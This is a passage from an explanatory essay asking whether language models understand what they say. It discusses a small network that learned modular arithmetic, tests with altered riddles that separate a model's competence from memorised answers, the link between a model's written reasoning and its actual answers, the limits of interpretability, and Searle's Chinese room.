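Each $k$ gives a different circle, on which the numbers go round $k$ times as fast. The right answer, 13, scores 1 on every circle. With $k = 1$ alone, 13 would barely beat 12, which scores 0.998. On the circle with $k = 20$, 12 scores only 0.44, but 30 scores 0.998. Adding the scores from the two circles gives 2.00 for 13, 1.44 for 12 and 1.58 for 30, so 13 is clearly ahead. The real network combined five circles.

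The researchers trained the network with a penalty for large weights, which favours compact solutions. They switched off parts of the network at different stages of training and found that the general method had formed gradually alongside the memorised sums, which then faded. A network can therefore start by parroting answers in one narrow task and later work them out by a general method.

Beckmann and Queloz think a language model combines mechanisms of all these levels with cruder ones, including plain memorisation. They don't conclude that it understands everything it says, and think one should ask which mechanism produced a given answer. The same approach works for parrots. Alex's use of "colour" for objects he had never seen looks like conceptual understanding, whereas his Korean number sequence was recitation.

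A sceptic can object that these standards are too low. A pocket calculator also applies a general method to new sums, and Searle would say that it understands nothing. Beckmann and Queloz could point out that the network learned its method, while engineers built the calculator's into it. That is a real difference in origin, but it is less clear why it should matter to what either one understands now.

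The breadth of the ability seems more important. Someone who understands clock arithmetic can use it to work out what day it will be in 100 days, and can explain why the method works. The tiny network can do neither, because it has the rule but almost nothing to connect it with. A chatbot that can apply a rule, explain it and recognise where it doesn't apply seems to have a stronger claim to understanding, even if none of its mechanisms is more impressive than the network's circles.

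### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does on a task, from competence, the underlying ability. A model may do well on a famous riddle because its training data included the answer. Millière and Buckner mention the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. If someone changes it to *two* kilograms of feathers, a model that still answers "they weigh the same" is relying on the familiar wording. Millière and Buckner report that such small changes have made models fail at problems they otherwise solved.

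The studies they cite for this date from 2023 and 2024. Like the altered false-belief stories, those studies provide little evidence about the models of late 2026. Testing those models requires new alterations, because the earlier ones may be in their training text.

Failure doesn't always show a lack of competence either. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, and Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found in 2024 that language models make the same kind of mistake. Few people would conclude from such mistakes that humans can't reason. A model that fails on one altered riddle may understand weight but fail to apply that understanding, so researchers need to test whether familiar wording leads it to make the same kind of error across many questions.

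When a model gives a correct explanation for its answer, that is evidence that it can produce the explanation, but not always that it reached the answer that way. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the validity of a model's written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether its answer was right. Some models even did better after training on steps that made no sense.

Researchers can settle some of these cases by looking at the mechanism, but they can't yet do this for a whole model. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team turned instead to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Given this difficulty, it's unlikely that anyone will soon be able to list everything a large model does and doesn't understand, and a failure to find a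 mechanism is weak evidence that the model lacks one.

A son can find out whether his mother understands "It's raining" by asking what will happen to the washing on the line, even though nobody has a complete account of her brain. Researchers could ask a chatbot the same question, change the weather report from rain to snow, and trace whether the new answer depends on the internal features that the report activated. If it did, and the same held for questions the model hadn't seen, they would have good evidence that it understood the sentence in the sense that Beckmann and Queloz describe. Searle would reply that the man in his Chinese room could do the model's computation by hand without understanding the sentence.
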